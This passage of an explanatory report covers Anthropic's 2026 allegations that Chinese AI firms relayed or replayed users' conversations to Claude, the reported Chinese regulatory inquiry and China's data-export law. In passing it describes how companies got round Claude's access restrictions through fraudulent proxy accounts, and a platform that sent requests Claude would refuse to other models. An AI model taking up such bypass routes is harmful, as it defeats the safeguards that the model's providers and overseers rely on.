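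US agencies can also compel companies to hand over foreigners' data, and the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States, partly for this reason. The test in European law is therefore how limited a government's powers are and whether foreigners can challenge their use. Kamp's stronger point is that DeepSeek's users have no effective legal remedy in China. She did not need to prove that anyone had read a German user's chats, because the GDPR requires the company to show that the data is protected.

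In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said that China protects data privacy by law and has never required, and never will require, companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. It also accused other governments of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. European regulators, however, are concerned about demands that Chinese law would allow, which the ministry's assurance does not cover.

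### Bans on government devices

A government that bans an app from its own devices is acting as an employer, so it doesn't need to show that the app's maker has broken any law. Most of the bans outside the United States cite a general risk. The table uses the reasons that Christakis and Raj collected.

| Government | Restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Agencies had to remove DeepSeek from all systems and devices | A national security risk identified by government agencies |
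| Belgium | Federal employees had to uninstall it from work devices | A risk assessment by the national cybersecurity centre; the minister called the ban preventive |
| Canada | The federal IT agency restricted it on mobile devices | Privacy concerns about collecting and keeping sensitive information |
| Czech Republic | The state administration could not use it | China's intelligence law, and no means of verifying how DeepSeek handles data |
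| Denmark | Parliament banned it from work devices | Possible surveillance |
| India | The finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT, on office devices | The confidentiality of government documents |
| Japan | Ministries restricted its use | DeepSeek's handling of personal data |
| Netherlands | Civil servants could not use it on government devices | Espionage |

South Korea came closest to citing a finding. Several ministries, including those for defence and foreign affairs, blocked DeepSeek before the app was removed from app stores. On 9 February 2025, the country's intelligence service said that the app collected typing patterns and could send chat records to servers owned by Chinese companies. The PIPC's inspection supported the claim about chats, but the one about typing is in doubt because DeepSeek said its policy described something it had never done.

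Britain let the public decide whether to use DeepSeek. Its National Cyber Security Centre warned that anything typed into the service would go to China and come under Chinese law. The Department for Work and Pensions barred its staff from using DeepSeek but allowed some other chatbots.

These restrictions mostly concern DeepSeek's app and website. They have much less effect on its published weights, whose downloads from the model library Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. That figure counts downloads of the weights, not use of the app, though some people cite it as evidence that regulators failed to slow DeepSeek down. India's technology minister drew the same distinction when he proposed hosting DeepSeek's models on Indian servers after security checks, even though the finance ministry had told its staff to avoid the app.

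## How did conversations with Chinese AI models end up at Anthropic?

South Korea's regulator had caught DeepSeek sending users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, an American competitor, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had sent users' conversations to its model Claude. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some requests as they came in and showed their customers Claude's answers. Xiaomi, it said, answered its customers itself but saved their conversations and ran them through Claude later.

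The allegations are part of a long report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, which also covers hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic could observe this leak unusually well because the conversations arrived on its own servers, but almost everything known about the case comes from Anthropic itself.

### Kimi and DeepSeek users who got Claude

According to Anthropic, Moonshot used a proxy service to get around the block on using Claude in China. Such services open accounts in bulk, using false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, and pass other people's requests through those accounts. When a customer sent a request to Kimi, Moonshot sometimes passed it to Claude through one of these accounts and presented Claude's reply as Kimi's. Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models.

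Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude in one ten-day period, the vast majority to Opus, one of the more powerful versions. They came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account sent an average of five to six requests a day, a volume that would not have stood out. Alibaba used its accounts much more heavily, sending nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts at the peak of its campaign, or roughly 850 a day from each.

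DeepSeek allegedly chose whose requests to relay. Many programmers use its models inside a coding agent made by another company or group, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's own Claude Code. These programs put recognisable text in their requests. DeepSeek looked for that text, tagged the users and sent requests from some of them to Opus. Some people who had set up Claude Code to run on a DeepSeek model may therefore have been using Claude instead.

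Anthropic does not explain how DeepSeek chose among the tagged users. Coding sessions are an obvious target because they record a model using tools to work through a long task, which Anthropic counts among the abilities that distillers want most.

Each relayed request also passed through the proxy service, whose operator could have saved and sold it, as some resellers reportedly do. Anthropic does not allege that Moonshot's or DeepSeek's proxies did this. Still, a customer whose contract or password was relayed has at least as much reason to worry about the proxy operator, whose business relies on stolen cards, as about Anthropic.

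Relaying makes it harder to tell how good a Chinese model is. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, an analysis for Taiwanese readers, that a customer who likes an answer from Kimi may be judging Claude. The problem affects testers who use Moonshot's service, but not those who download Kimi's weights and run them on their own machines.

Moonshot may also have relayed requests to Claude to save computing power, which it was short of in July 2026. It did not need its own chips for any request that Claude answered. Anthropic does not suggest this motive, and it gives no dates for the ten-day period, so it is unclear whether the relaying coincided with the shortage.

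### Xiaomi's saved conversations

Xiaomi saved whole customer sessions with its MiMo models, including the customers' requests and MiMo's replies, and later replayed them to Claude to produce training material. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi had shown customers anything written by Claude. Claude rebuilt the software environments programmers had been working in, turned long conversations into cleaner ones, wrote imitation conversations between a developer and a model, and graded answers. Over 20 days in March and April 2026, Xiaomi sent Claude more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts.

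A replay is even harder for the customer to notice than a relayed request, because it does not change or delay the answer and can happen weeks after the conversation has ended. A programmer who tried MiMo once could have had that session sent to Claude the following month.

Many of the sessions had come through model routers that are popular in the United States and Europe. The sessions contained names, contact details, company data and other sensitive information from hundreds of Xiaomi's users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic had no indication that any of the data belonged to people from the United States. There were far fewer users than requests, partly because one coding session can produce many requests.

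Anthropic says that Xiaomi "may" have planned this from the start. Xiaomi launched its MiMo-V2-Pro model with a free trial and then extended it, which attracted developers from around the world. Most of the replays began just as the trial was ending. This timing fits a plan to collect conversations, but it fits equally well with Xiaomi offering the trial for publicity, as many companies do, and later finding a use for the data it had saved.

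### Transcripts from resellers

The allegations against SenseTime and MiniMax concern people who were trying to use Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which logged their conversations and sold them. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for face recognition, allegedly bought transcripts of these conversations from data vendors. The users' information went from a US model to a Chinese developer, the opposite direction from that of Kimi's users.

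Anthropic says MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose its connection to MiniMax. The service sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training. If so, people who used the service to reach Claude were giving their prompts to one of Anthropic's competitors.

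This is one of the weaker inferences in the report. A reseller can make money without keeping anyone's conversations, and MiniMax would have good reason to hide its ownership of a business that breaks Anthropic's rules. Anthropic has not named the shell company or published evidence that MiniMax's training data includes conversations from the shell company's customers.

The other two companies on Anthropic's list are Alibaba and Zhipu. Besides collecting training material, Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models. Zhipu used Claude to clean and grade training data. Several of the seven companies also tried to obtain the hidden reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, which is valuable for training other models.

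### The numbers

An exchange is one request and its answer. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for all of May, June and July.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Were its own users' conversations involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million | Not alleged |
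| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 | Yes, relayed live |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 | Yes, relayed live |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 | Not alleged |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 | Yes, saved and replayed |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Not alleged; it allegedly bought transcripts of other services' users |
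| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Allegedly those of customers of its shell company |

Alibaba accounts for four fifths of the roughly 190 million exchanges, so most of the traffic has no alleged connection with leaked conversations.

The totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek cover everything Anthropic attributes to each company, including prompts that the company's own staff or software wrote to collect Claude's answers, so they are not counts of leaked conversations either. In the ten-day sample, Moonshot relayed about 30,000 customer requests a day, roughly an eighth of its average daily traffic over the three months. If those ten days were typical, Moonshot relayed between 2 and 3 million customer requests in all, but Anthropic does not say whether they were. It gives no similar sample for DeepSeek, so the number of DeepSeek users' requests that reached Claude is unknown.

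Some news reports have blurred these differences. NDTV Profit wrote that DeepSeek had rerouted more than 12.1 million exchanges to Claude, treating the total as relayed traffic. In *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, Stan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused all seven companies of relaying customer requests, but Anthropic accused only Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing so live.

ByteDance is the only leading Chinese developer missing from the list. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

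### What the conversations contained

Anthropic describes five cases in which Moonshot or DeepSeek relayed sensitive information. In the first, a Kimi user uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from an archive of footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside Chinese military sites and others outside a major state-owned company and institutes linked to the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state defence and electronics group. Anthropic thinks the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, but it does not explain how it ruled out others who might have access to the cameras, such as a police officer or a private contractor.

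The person filmed by the cameras may never have used Kimi, and was even less likely than the customer to find out that Moonshot had relayed the data.

In the second case, an engineer was using Kimi to build an internal system for a large state-owned company. The engineer's requests contained working login credentials and internal code from several major Chinese companies, including well-known technology firms. In the third, an employee of a Chinese technology company asked DeepSeek to analyse internal documents, and DeepSeek passed on the full specifications of the company's flagship AI programme, along with its organisation and strategic goals.

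DeepSeek also relayed requests from engineers building a case management system for a city police force in China. One tool they built used a person's national ID number to compare the person's movements with police records. In the last case, DeepSeek relayed requests from someone doing IT work with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Those requests included working credentials for a Russian government database.

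Working credentials are the most urgent of these leaks because anyone who sees them in transit can use them until the owner changes them, and the owner must first learn that they have leaked. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it does not say whether it warned the Chinese companies or the Russian agency.

Anthropic also doesn't explain how it knew that the credentials worked. It could have learned this without trying them, because when a coding agent logs in to a database during a task, the result goes back to the model as part of the conversation.

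Anthropic picked these cases from a very large body of traffic, and it describes the cases in its report as a whole as its most notable rather than typical ones. They show how serious a single relayed request could be, but not how many of the requests contained secrets. Most of the requests may have been routine programming questions.

### How Anthropic traced the requests

Anthropic's records can show directly which accounts sent which requests to Claude. To attribute those requests to Moonshot or DeepSeek, Anthropic has to work out who was using the accounts, which proxy services are designed to hide.

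*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post that set out Anthropic's February accusations, gives the company's fullest explanation of how it traces accounts to the companies behind them. Anthropic compares the accounts' internet addresses, looks for signs of shared equipment and examines the requests' metadata. In the earlier campaigns, it says, it used metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek and found metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, while the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public plans for new products. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own systems.

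These are reasonable methods, and a match with a named employee would be hard to explain away. In September, however, Anthropic attributed the campaigns to specific companies "with high confidence" without saying which evidence supported which accusation. Readers have to assume that the evidence against Moonshot in the summer was as good as the evidence Anthropic described in the winter.

Shared proxies also make the counting difficult. In February Anthropic described one proxy network that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September it said that some accounts used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore cannot assign all of an account's requests to one company, and its totals depend on how well it separated the traffic.

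Anthropic's figures for Alibaba have changed a great deal. Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of some 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, as Stan reported in August. The September total is more than five times as high, yet Anthropic describes one group of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second group whose size it does not give. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) discussed the earlier accusation on 25 June, so the September total may cover more weeks. Anthropic has not published an explanation of how the two sets of figures fit together.

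### Were these really Moonshot's customers?

Even if Moonshot controlled the accounts, Anthropic still had to show that customers had written the requests, since Moonshot's own engineers might have written them as tests. The content suggests that customers wrote them, because it would be strange for Moonshot to invent hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu or to have another company's working passwords to use in a test.

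Anthropic cannot see a Kimi user's screen, so it must also have inferred that customers received Claude's answers. Conversations with several turns could provide good evidence, because each new request normally includes the earlier messages. If a user replies to something Claude wrote, the user must have seen it. In replayed sessions, the earlier answers would be MiMo's. Anthropic may have used this difference to tell relaying from replaying, but it has not said so or published the conversations.

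Alternatively, an intermediary rather than Moonshot may have switched the models. Anthropic's report describes a platform for life scientists that sent requests to Claude, except those Claude would refuse, which it sent to other companies' models. A Chinese platform that offered both Kimi and Claude could split one conversation between them, leaving confusing traces in Anthropic's records. This explanation fits DeepSeek less well, because Anthropic describes a check that DeepSeek ran on incoming requests before choosing which to relay. That is a detailed claim about DeepSeek's internal system, but Anthropic does not say how it learned of the check.

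Anthropic published no internet addresses, account records or sample conversations that would let outsiders check the accusations. The same report did list web domains, a server address and app names for a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic has some good reasons to withhold the evidence here, since publishing the conversations would expose the customers a second time and detailed evidence could help the companies avoid detection.

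A researcher without access to those records could still test the claim by sending Kimi or DeepSeek many requests that each contain a unique, meaningless phrase, then asking Anthropic to search its records for the phrases. Matches would prove that the requests had reached Claude. Finding no matches would be only weak evidence that no requests were relayed last summer, because a company could have stopped relaying them as soon as the accusation became public.

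Asking the model what it is would be a much less reliable test. Kimi has sometimes called itself Claude, but China-US Focus quotes Claude's view that a user's settings or prompt are the likely reason. A model trained on Claude's answers could also pick up the name, so the reply does not show whether the model is relaying conversations to Claude or was distilled from it.

### Anthropic's interests

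Anthropic has much to gain from the accusation. Chinese developers sell competing models at lower prices, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published the report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic also supports US limits on advanced chip exports to China, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. Moonshot's customers have a reason to leave if they agree with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, who told reporters that if Anthropic or one of its competitors did what Moonshot had done, "that would be a large privacy scandal".

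The report is embarrassing for Anthropic in other ways, however. In it, Anthropic admits that companies it had tried to exclude used Claude about 190 million times. Anthropic also made specific claims that Moonshot could check against its own records and deny, such as the number of accounts and the use of Claude to answer Kimi's customers. If Anthropic had invented the story, it would probably have kept it vaguer.

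Shortly before Anthropic published its report, US security agencies accused leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation. The accusation supports the general claim that the companies were extracting material from US models, but it was about copying capabilities and adds little to the claim that they passed on their customers' conversations.

### Did the companies tell their customers?

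Anthropic is inconsistent about whether customers knew their requests were being forwarded to Claude. It says that Moonshot "silently" forwarded requests and that the engineer at the state-owned company had no way of knowing, but it also writes, "We do not know if Moonshot notified their customers". It says that DeepSeek relayed requests without informing customers, then says in the next sentence that customers were "likely" unaware. The more cautious statements are safer to rely on, because Anthropic can see what reached Claude but not what a company told its customers in an email or a contract.

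A company's terms of service and privacy policy could partly answer the question. Many companies reserve the right to send data to outside firms that help provide a service, and a vague clause like this might be the only notice a customer received. A police contractor who read it would hardly learn that a US company was going to receive the files. Anthropic says the practices probably violate privacy laws and the companies' own terms, but it does not quote the terms or name the laws.

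The companies have done little to explain this. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside business hours, NDTV Profit reported. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not immediately answered the February accusations either, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. Their silence is not an admission, since a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, particularly if a press statement could later contradict what it tells a regulator.

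The day before Anthropic's report came out, China's government responded to the broader charge that Chinese companies were distilling US models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. This response did not address the new complaint that Chinese companies gave away their own users' data.

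Chinese-language coverage focused on the new complaint. Caixin, a leading Chinese business publication, put the alleged leak of Chinese users' data in the headline of its 12 September article, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In Singapore, Zaobao's *Anthropic指中国AI公司疑将军警内部信息发给美国AI* led with the suspected military and police information. On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating the two companies, neither of which had yet commented publicly.

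## How is China investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot?

The Information reported on 22 September 2026 that the CAC had summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had accused and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. China's government had dismissed US complaints about distillation, but the claim that the two companies had passed customers' conversations to Claude was different because, if true, it meant that a US company had received information from Chinese police systems and from cameras outside Chinese military sites.

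### What the CAC has reportedly done

Officials went to both companies' offices and interviewed senior executives and other staff to judge how serious any violations were, according to a summary of the story in The Standard. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* adds that the CAC was examining whether data about the police, the military and state-linked companies had reached US models. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *涉將敏感數據傳至Claude 美媒：陸調查DeepSeek、月之暗面* that the officials were also assessing the companies' intentions and had not decided whether to punish them.

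All of this comes from one story with unnamed sources. Dozens of outlets repeated it, so their coverage doesn't confirm it. Lianhe Zaobao's *据报中国调查DeepSeek和月之暗面数据安全问题*, for example, cites Bloomberg, which was relaying The Information.

Some coverage also makes it look as if the Chinese government has responded. 聯合新聞網 follows its account of the relaying with a remark by Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, that she did not know the specifics. She said this on 11 September, 11 days before the inquiry became public. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2026*, she was answering a question about another part of Anthropic's report, the alleged use of Claude to gather information on Uyghurs, religious communities and Chinese people abroad. The transcript for the day after the story appeared, *Foreign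 Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 23, 2026*, does not mention the inquiry.

By early December 2026 the CAC had not publicly confirmed the inquiry, and no penalty or other outcome had become public. The inquiry may still be under way. China's Administrative Penalty Law normally gives an agency 90 days to decide on a penalty after it formally opens a case, though other rules can change the deadline. Even if the CAC opened a case on the day the story appeared, the 90 days would run until 21 December. The CAC may also have questioned the companies without opening a case.

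The Personal Information Protection Law allows the CAC to investigate by questioning people, copying contracts and records, and inspecting equipment on a company's premises. Stan notes that the CAC can also order products withdrawn without going to court.

Investigators could use these powers to answer questions that Anthropic could not answer from its own records, such as whether Moonshot paid a proxy service and what it told its customers. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, so DeepSeek should still have its logs from July. Moonshot's earliest alleged traffic was in May, so the law required it to keep those logs only until November. But Moonshot allegedly saved some of the relayed conversations as training material. If it still has them, investigators could read what it sent.

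### The law on sending data abroad

China regulates data exports through several laws. The Data Security Law of 2021 protects data according to the harm its loss could do to the country, while the Personal Information Protection Law of the same year protects the people the data describes. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017, whose amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to secure their networks. The CAC's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024) set the thresholds for a state security assessment, in which the CAC examines a planned export and can refuse it.

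| What the company wants to send abroad | What it must do first |
|---|---|
| Any amount of important data | Pass a state security assessment |
| Personal information about 1 million people or more, none of it sensitive | Pass a state security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information about 10,000 people or more | Pass a state security assessment |
| Personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people, none of it sensitive | Sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient, or obtain a certificate |
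| Sensitive personal information about fewer than 10,000 people | Sign the standard contract, or obtain a certificate |
| Personal information about fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of these procedures |

The count restarts each January. It counts people, not requests, so the 300,000 requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed in ten days do not show whether the company crossed a threshold. Some exports are exempt, such as those needed to book a foreign hotel for a customer. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as major power and telecommunications networks, face stricter rules and need an assessment to export almost any personal information.

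Sensitive personal information includes medical records, biometric data and records of a person's movements. When a company sends personal information abroad, whether or not it is sensitive, Article 39 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to identify the recipient to the people concerned and explain the reason for the transfer. A company that relies on consent must ask for it separately, so a customer who accepts general terms has not agreed to the export.

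Important data is harder to identify, because the official definition is broad enough to include data that could threaten the economy, social stability or public health. But under the CAC's 2024 provisions, a company need not apply for an assessment of important data unless the authorities have told it that its data is important or have published a description that covers the data. Rules for the car industry contain one such description, which includes information about the people and vehicles moving around military zones. Those rules don't apply to chatbots, but they suggest how officials would regard footage from cameras outside Chinese military sites.

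State secrets come under a separate law, revised in 2024. They can include military activities and criminal investigations, and officials classify them at one of three levels. If it is unclear whether something is secret, the state secrecy administration decides, not the CAC. The law forbids people to send secrets over the internet without approved protection. A police employee who typed a classified record into an ordinary chatbot would break the law even if the record never left China.

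Article 11 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) also forbids chatbot companies from unlawfully sharing users' inputs with others, regardless of how sensitive those inputs are. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, including through an API.

The largest fines are for misusing personal information. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its previous year's turnover, and a responsible manager up to 1 million yuan. The maximum for exporting important data illegally is 10 million yuan. The amended Cybersecurity Law also allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, but only for exceptionally serious damage, such as a failure that disables critical infrastructure. For a large data leak without such damage, the usual limit is 2 million yuan.

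A large company could therefore pay a far larger fine for mishandling its customers' addresses than for exporting data that affects national security. Regulators can also suspend a business or cancel its licence for exporting important data, and leaks of state secrets can lead to prison. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, people who illegally supply secrets to foreigners normally face five to ten years in prison, or life in the most serious cases. That crime requires intent, but Article 398 also punishes serious leaks caused by negligence.

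### One relayed request

Engineers allegedly used DeepSeek while building software for a city police force. One of them could have pasted a real record of someone's movements into a prompt to find out why a tool was failing, and DeepSeek could have relayed that prompt to Claude.

The engineer gave the record to a Chinese company inside China, so this was not an export, but it may still have broken the law. Article 40 of the Data Security Law forbids contractors working on government systems from passing official data to others without permission. The police force also had a duty to supervise its contractor.

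DeepSeek would be the exporter, because it decided to send the record to a foreign model. If the proxy service was in China and sent the data across the border itself, the service might also be liable. DeepSeek would hardly escape responsibility by using the service, since the law places the main duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal information.

DeepSeek would then need a legal basis for sending the record. The engineer could not consent on behalf of the person in it, who probably did not know DeepSeek was involved. Police can use such records without consent when their duties require it, but that would not entitle DeepSeek to use them to improve its own model.

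The required procedure would depend on what the record contained. If the authorities had designated it as important data, DeepSeek would have needed an assessment before sending even one record. Otherwise, a history of one person's movements is sensitive personal information, and an assessment would be required once such data covered 10,000 people. Below that threshold, DeepSeek would still have needed a standard contract with the foreign recipient or a certificate. It could hardly have signed such a contract with Anthropic if, as alleged, it was reaching Claude through fraudulent accounts.

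The police would in any case have needed a risk assessment to send the record abroad themselves, because Article 36 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires state bodies to store in China any personal information they handle and to assess the risks before exporting it. If the record was a state secret, none of the export procedures in the table would have made the transfer legal.

It is also possible that the engineer pasted only code. Anthropic's published description does not make clear whether the engineers' requests contained real records. Code for a police system may be confidential and could help an attacker find weaknesses, but it is personal information only if it contains details about someone. The CAC would need to see the prompts to know which rules DeepSeek had broken.

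An engineer for a state-owned company allegedly sent working passwords to Kimi. A password for a shared company account usually contains no personal information, and it is not important data just because a state-owned company uses it. Moonshot would still have had to protect the passwords under Article 11 of the AI measures, and the state-owned company might have a trade secret claim.

The consequences would be much worse if the password opened a database of important data and somebody abroad used it to copy the contents. The state-owned company could check its login records for this, but only if it knew which password had leaked. Moonshot could identify the password from the prompts, if it kept them.

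In their defense, the two companies could argue that the customers had no right to upload the data, that nobody had told the companies it was important, or that they never read the prompts their software forwarded. The last argument might help against an accusation of deliberately leaking secrets. It would help much less with personal information, because a company that forwards thousands of customers' conversations should expect some to contain names and contact details.

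The investigators' reported interest in intent fits these rules. Intent separates the crime of supplying secrets from a negligent leak. It can also affect an ordinary fine, because the Administrative Penalty Law generally exempts a company that can prove it was not at fault. If Moonshot used thousands of false accounts to reach Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the company would have difficulty arguing that the relaying was an accident.

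### Why Alibaba is reportedly not the focus

Alibaba's alleged campaign was more than four times as large as Moonshot's and DeepSeek's combined. Stan recounts that Jing Yang, one of the two reporters on the original story, wrote that the CAC had focused on the smaller campaigns because of the examples in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic does not allege that Alibaba passed on anything like the police files or the footage from outside military sites. Alibaba may have broken Anthropic's rules by using Claude and given Anthropic some idea of what it was working on, but a company can reveal its own plans without betraying its customers. If the CAC is concerned about Chinese data leaving the country, the content of the exchanges matters more than their number.

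Alibaba's size may have helped it, but size has not always protected the company. China's competition regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan in 2021.

Xiaomi's absence from the inquiry is harder to explain, because it too allegedly sent its users' conversations to Claude. But many of these had come through routers popular outside China. The CAC's 2024 provisions exempt information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again, as long as it added no personal information or important data from inside China. Xiaomi may therefore have needed no assessment for many of the conversations, although it would still have needed a lawful reason to use them. Public accounts of the inquiry do not mention this exemption, so it is only a possible explanation.

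### What happened to DiDi

The best-known precedent involves DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company. DiDi's shares began trading in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the DiDi app. Officials from seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, moved into DiDi's offices on 16 July.

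More than a year later, on 21 July 2022, the CAC announced fines of 8.026 billion yuan (then about $1.2 billion) for DiDi and 1 million yuan each for its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing. The company's fine was about 4.6% of its 2021 revenue, close to the legal limit of 5%. DiDi had already left the New York Stock Exchange, and its app did not return to Chinese app stores until January 2023.

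The CAC listed 16 violations involving 64.7 billion pieces of personal information. For example, DiDi had collected facial recognition data on 107 million passengers and stored the ID numbers of more than 57 million drivers in plain text. The CAC also said DiDi had seriously affected national security, but it kept the details secret. Its published list did not include sending data to the United States, though many people had linked the case to DiDi's New York listing.

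An inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot could follow a similar course, with visits by officials, a long silence and a public account that omits the most sensitive findings. But so far the CAC has treated these companies much more gently than DiDi. The CAC itself announced the DiDi review and had the app removed from stores within days. It has announced nothing about the AI companies and has not publicly ordered them to stop accepting users.

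DiDi's fine is a poor guide to what DeepSeek and Moonshot might pay. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection of yearly income from current subscriptions and contracts, was $1 billion in August 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. A fine of 5% of that amount would be $50 million. The law uses the previous year's turnover, so a fine decided in 2026 would be based on Moonshot's 2025 sales, which were presumably lower. A delay until 2027 could raise the maximum considerably, as Moonshot hopes to double its recurring revenue by the end of 2026.

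Other cases suggest that DiDi's penalty was exceptional. In September 2023 the CAC fined CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, 50 million yuan for mishandling personal information, after a cybersecurity review that had begun 15 months earlier. In September 2025 the authorities announced that police had penalised the Shanghai branch of the fashion company Dior for sending customers' information to France without an assessment, a standard contract or a certificate. Dior had also failed to obtain separate consent. The authorities did not publish the amount of any fine. The Dior case is legally closer to the accusation against Moonshot and DeepSeek, though it involved shoppers' data rather than police files.

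A public penalty would also be awkward for the CAC because explaining it would probably mean acknowledging that Chinese companies had secretly used Claude. That would support part of Anthropic's account just after the Commerce Ministry had called US distillation claims groundless. On 19 September, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV, had directed the privacy complaint at Anthropic instead, writing that using Anthropic amounts to giving data to the United States (聯合新聞網). The CAC could avoid this public acknowledgement by privately ordering the companies to change their practices.

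### Investors, audits and Moonshot's listing

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was listed when the story appeared, so investors sold shares in other Chinese AI developers. In Hong Kong, Z.ai fell by as much as 7.4% and MiniMax by as much as 6.3%, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*. Alibaba fell by 4.2%, while Xiaomi and Tencent each lost about 2.5%.

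Tencent's shares fell even though Anthropic had not accused it of anything, which suggests that investors were worried about regulation of the whole industry. Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, said investors feared closer scrutiny and did not know how far it would go. Expectations that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would discuss AI at a summit that week may also have affected share prices. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax are their largest falls during trading, and their losses at the end of the day may have been smaller.

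Rahmoune (2026) reports in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI companies have begun their own audits. The companies' names and findings are not public. A useful audit would trace where prompts go after they reach the company, including any outside services that engineers use to test or train models. It might find that prompts were being relayed without senior managers' knowledge.

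Some of the audits that Rahmoune mentions may have been due even without the inquiry. Since May 2025, Chinese rules have required companies that handle personal information on more than 10 million people to audit their compliance at least once every two years. Regulators can also order a company to hire an outside auditor after a serious leak.

Moonshot's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong could reveal more about the inquiry. Wallstreet-online, citing unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, reports that Moonshot is close to finishing the restructuring it needs and could list in early 2027, raising up to $5 billion. China's securities regulator must first accept a filing from the company. The regulator's 2023 rules on overseas listings, which also cover Hong Kong, bar a company under formal investigation for a suspected crime or a major violation from listing until the authorities reach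 a clear conclusion.

If the regulator lets the listing go ahead, Moonshot is probably not under a formal investigation of that kind, though the CAC could still have warned it privately or settled the matter with a small penalty. A delay would be harder to interpret, because volatile markets could also hold up the listing. Moonshot would have to disclose in its prospectus any regulatory action that could seriously harm the business, and the prospectus could be the first document to confirm that the CAC questioned its staff.

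## How did researchers trace leaked prompts to MiniMax?

The evidence about MiniMax comes from an experiment, whereas the case against Moonshot and DeepSeek depends mostly on records that only Anthropic and the two companies hold. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the US security firm Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets, then watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. HD Moore, the firm's chief research officer, led the work and published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). The post described a Chinese AI developer without naming it, but Moore later told Reuters that it was MiniMax.

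### How the canaries worked

A canary is a unique fake secret that reveals a leak when somebody uses it. It can alert the owner to a theft that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it cannot prevent one. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* recommends the same technique for protecting model weights.

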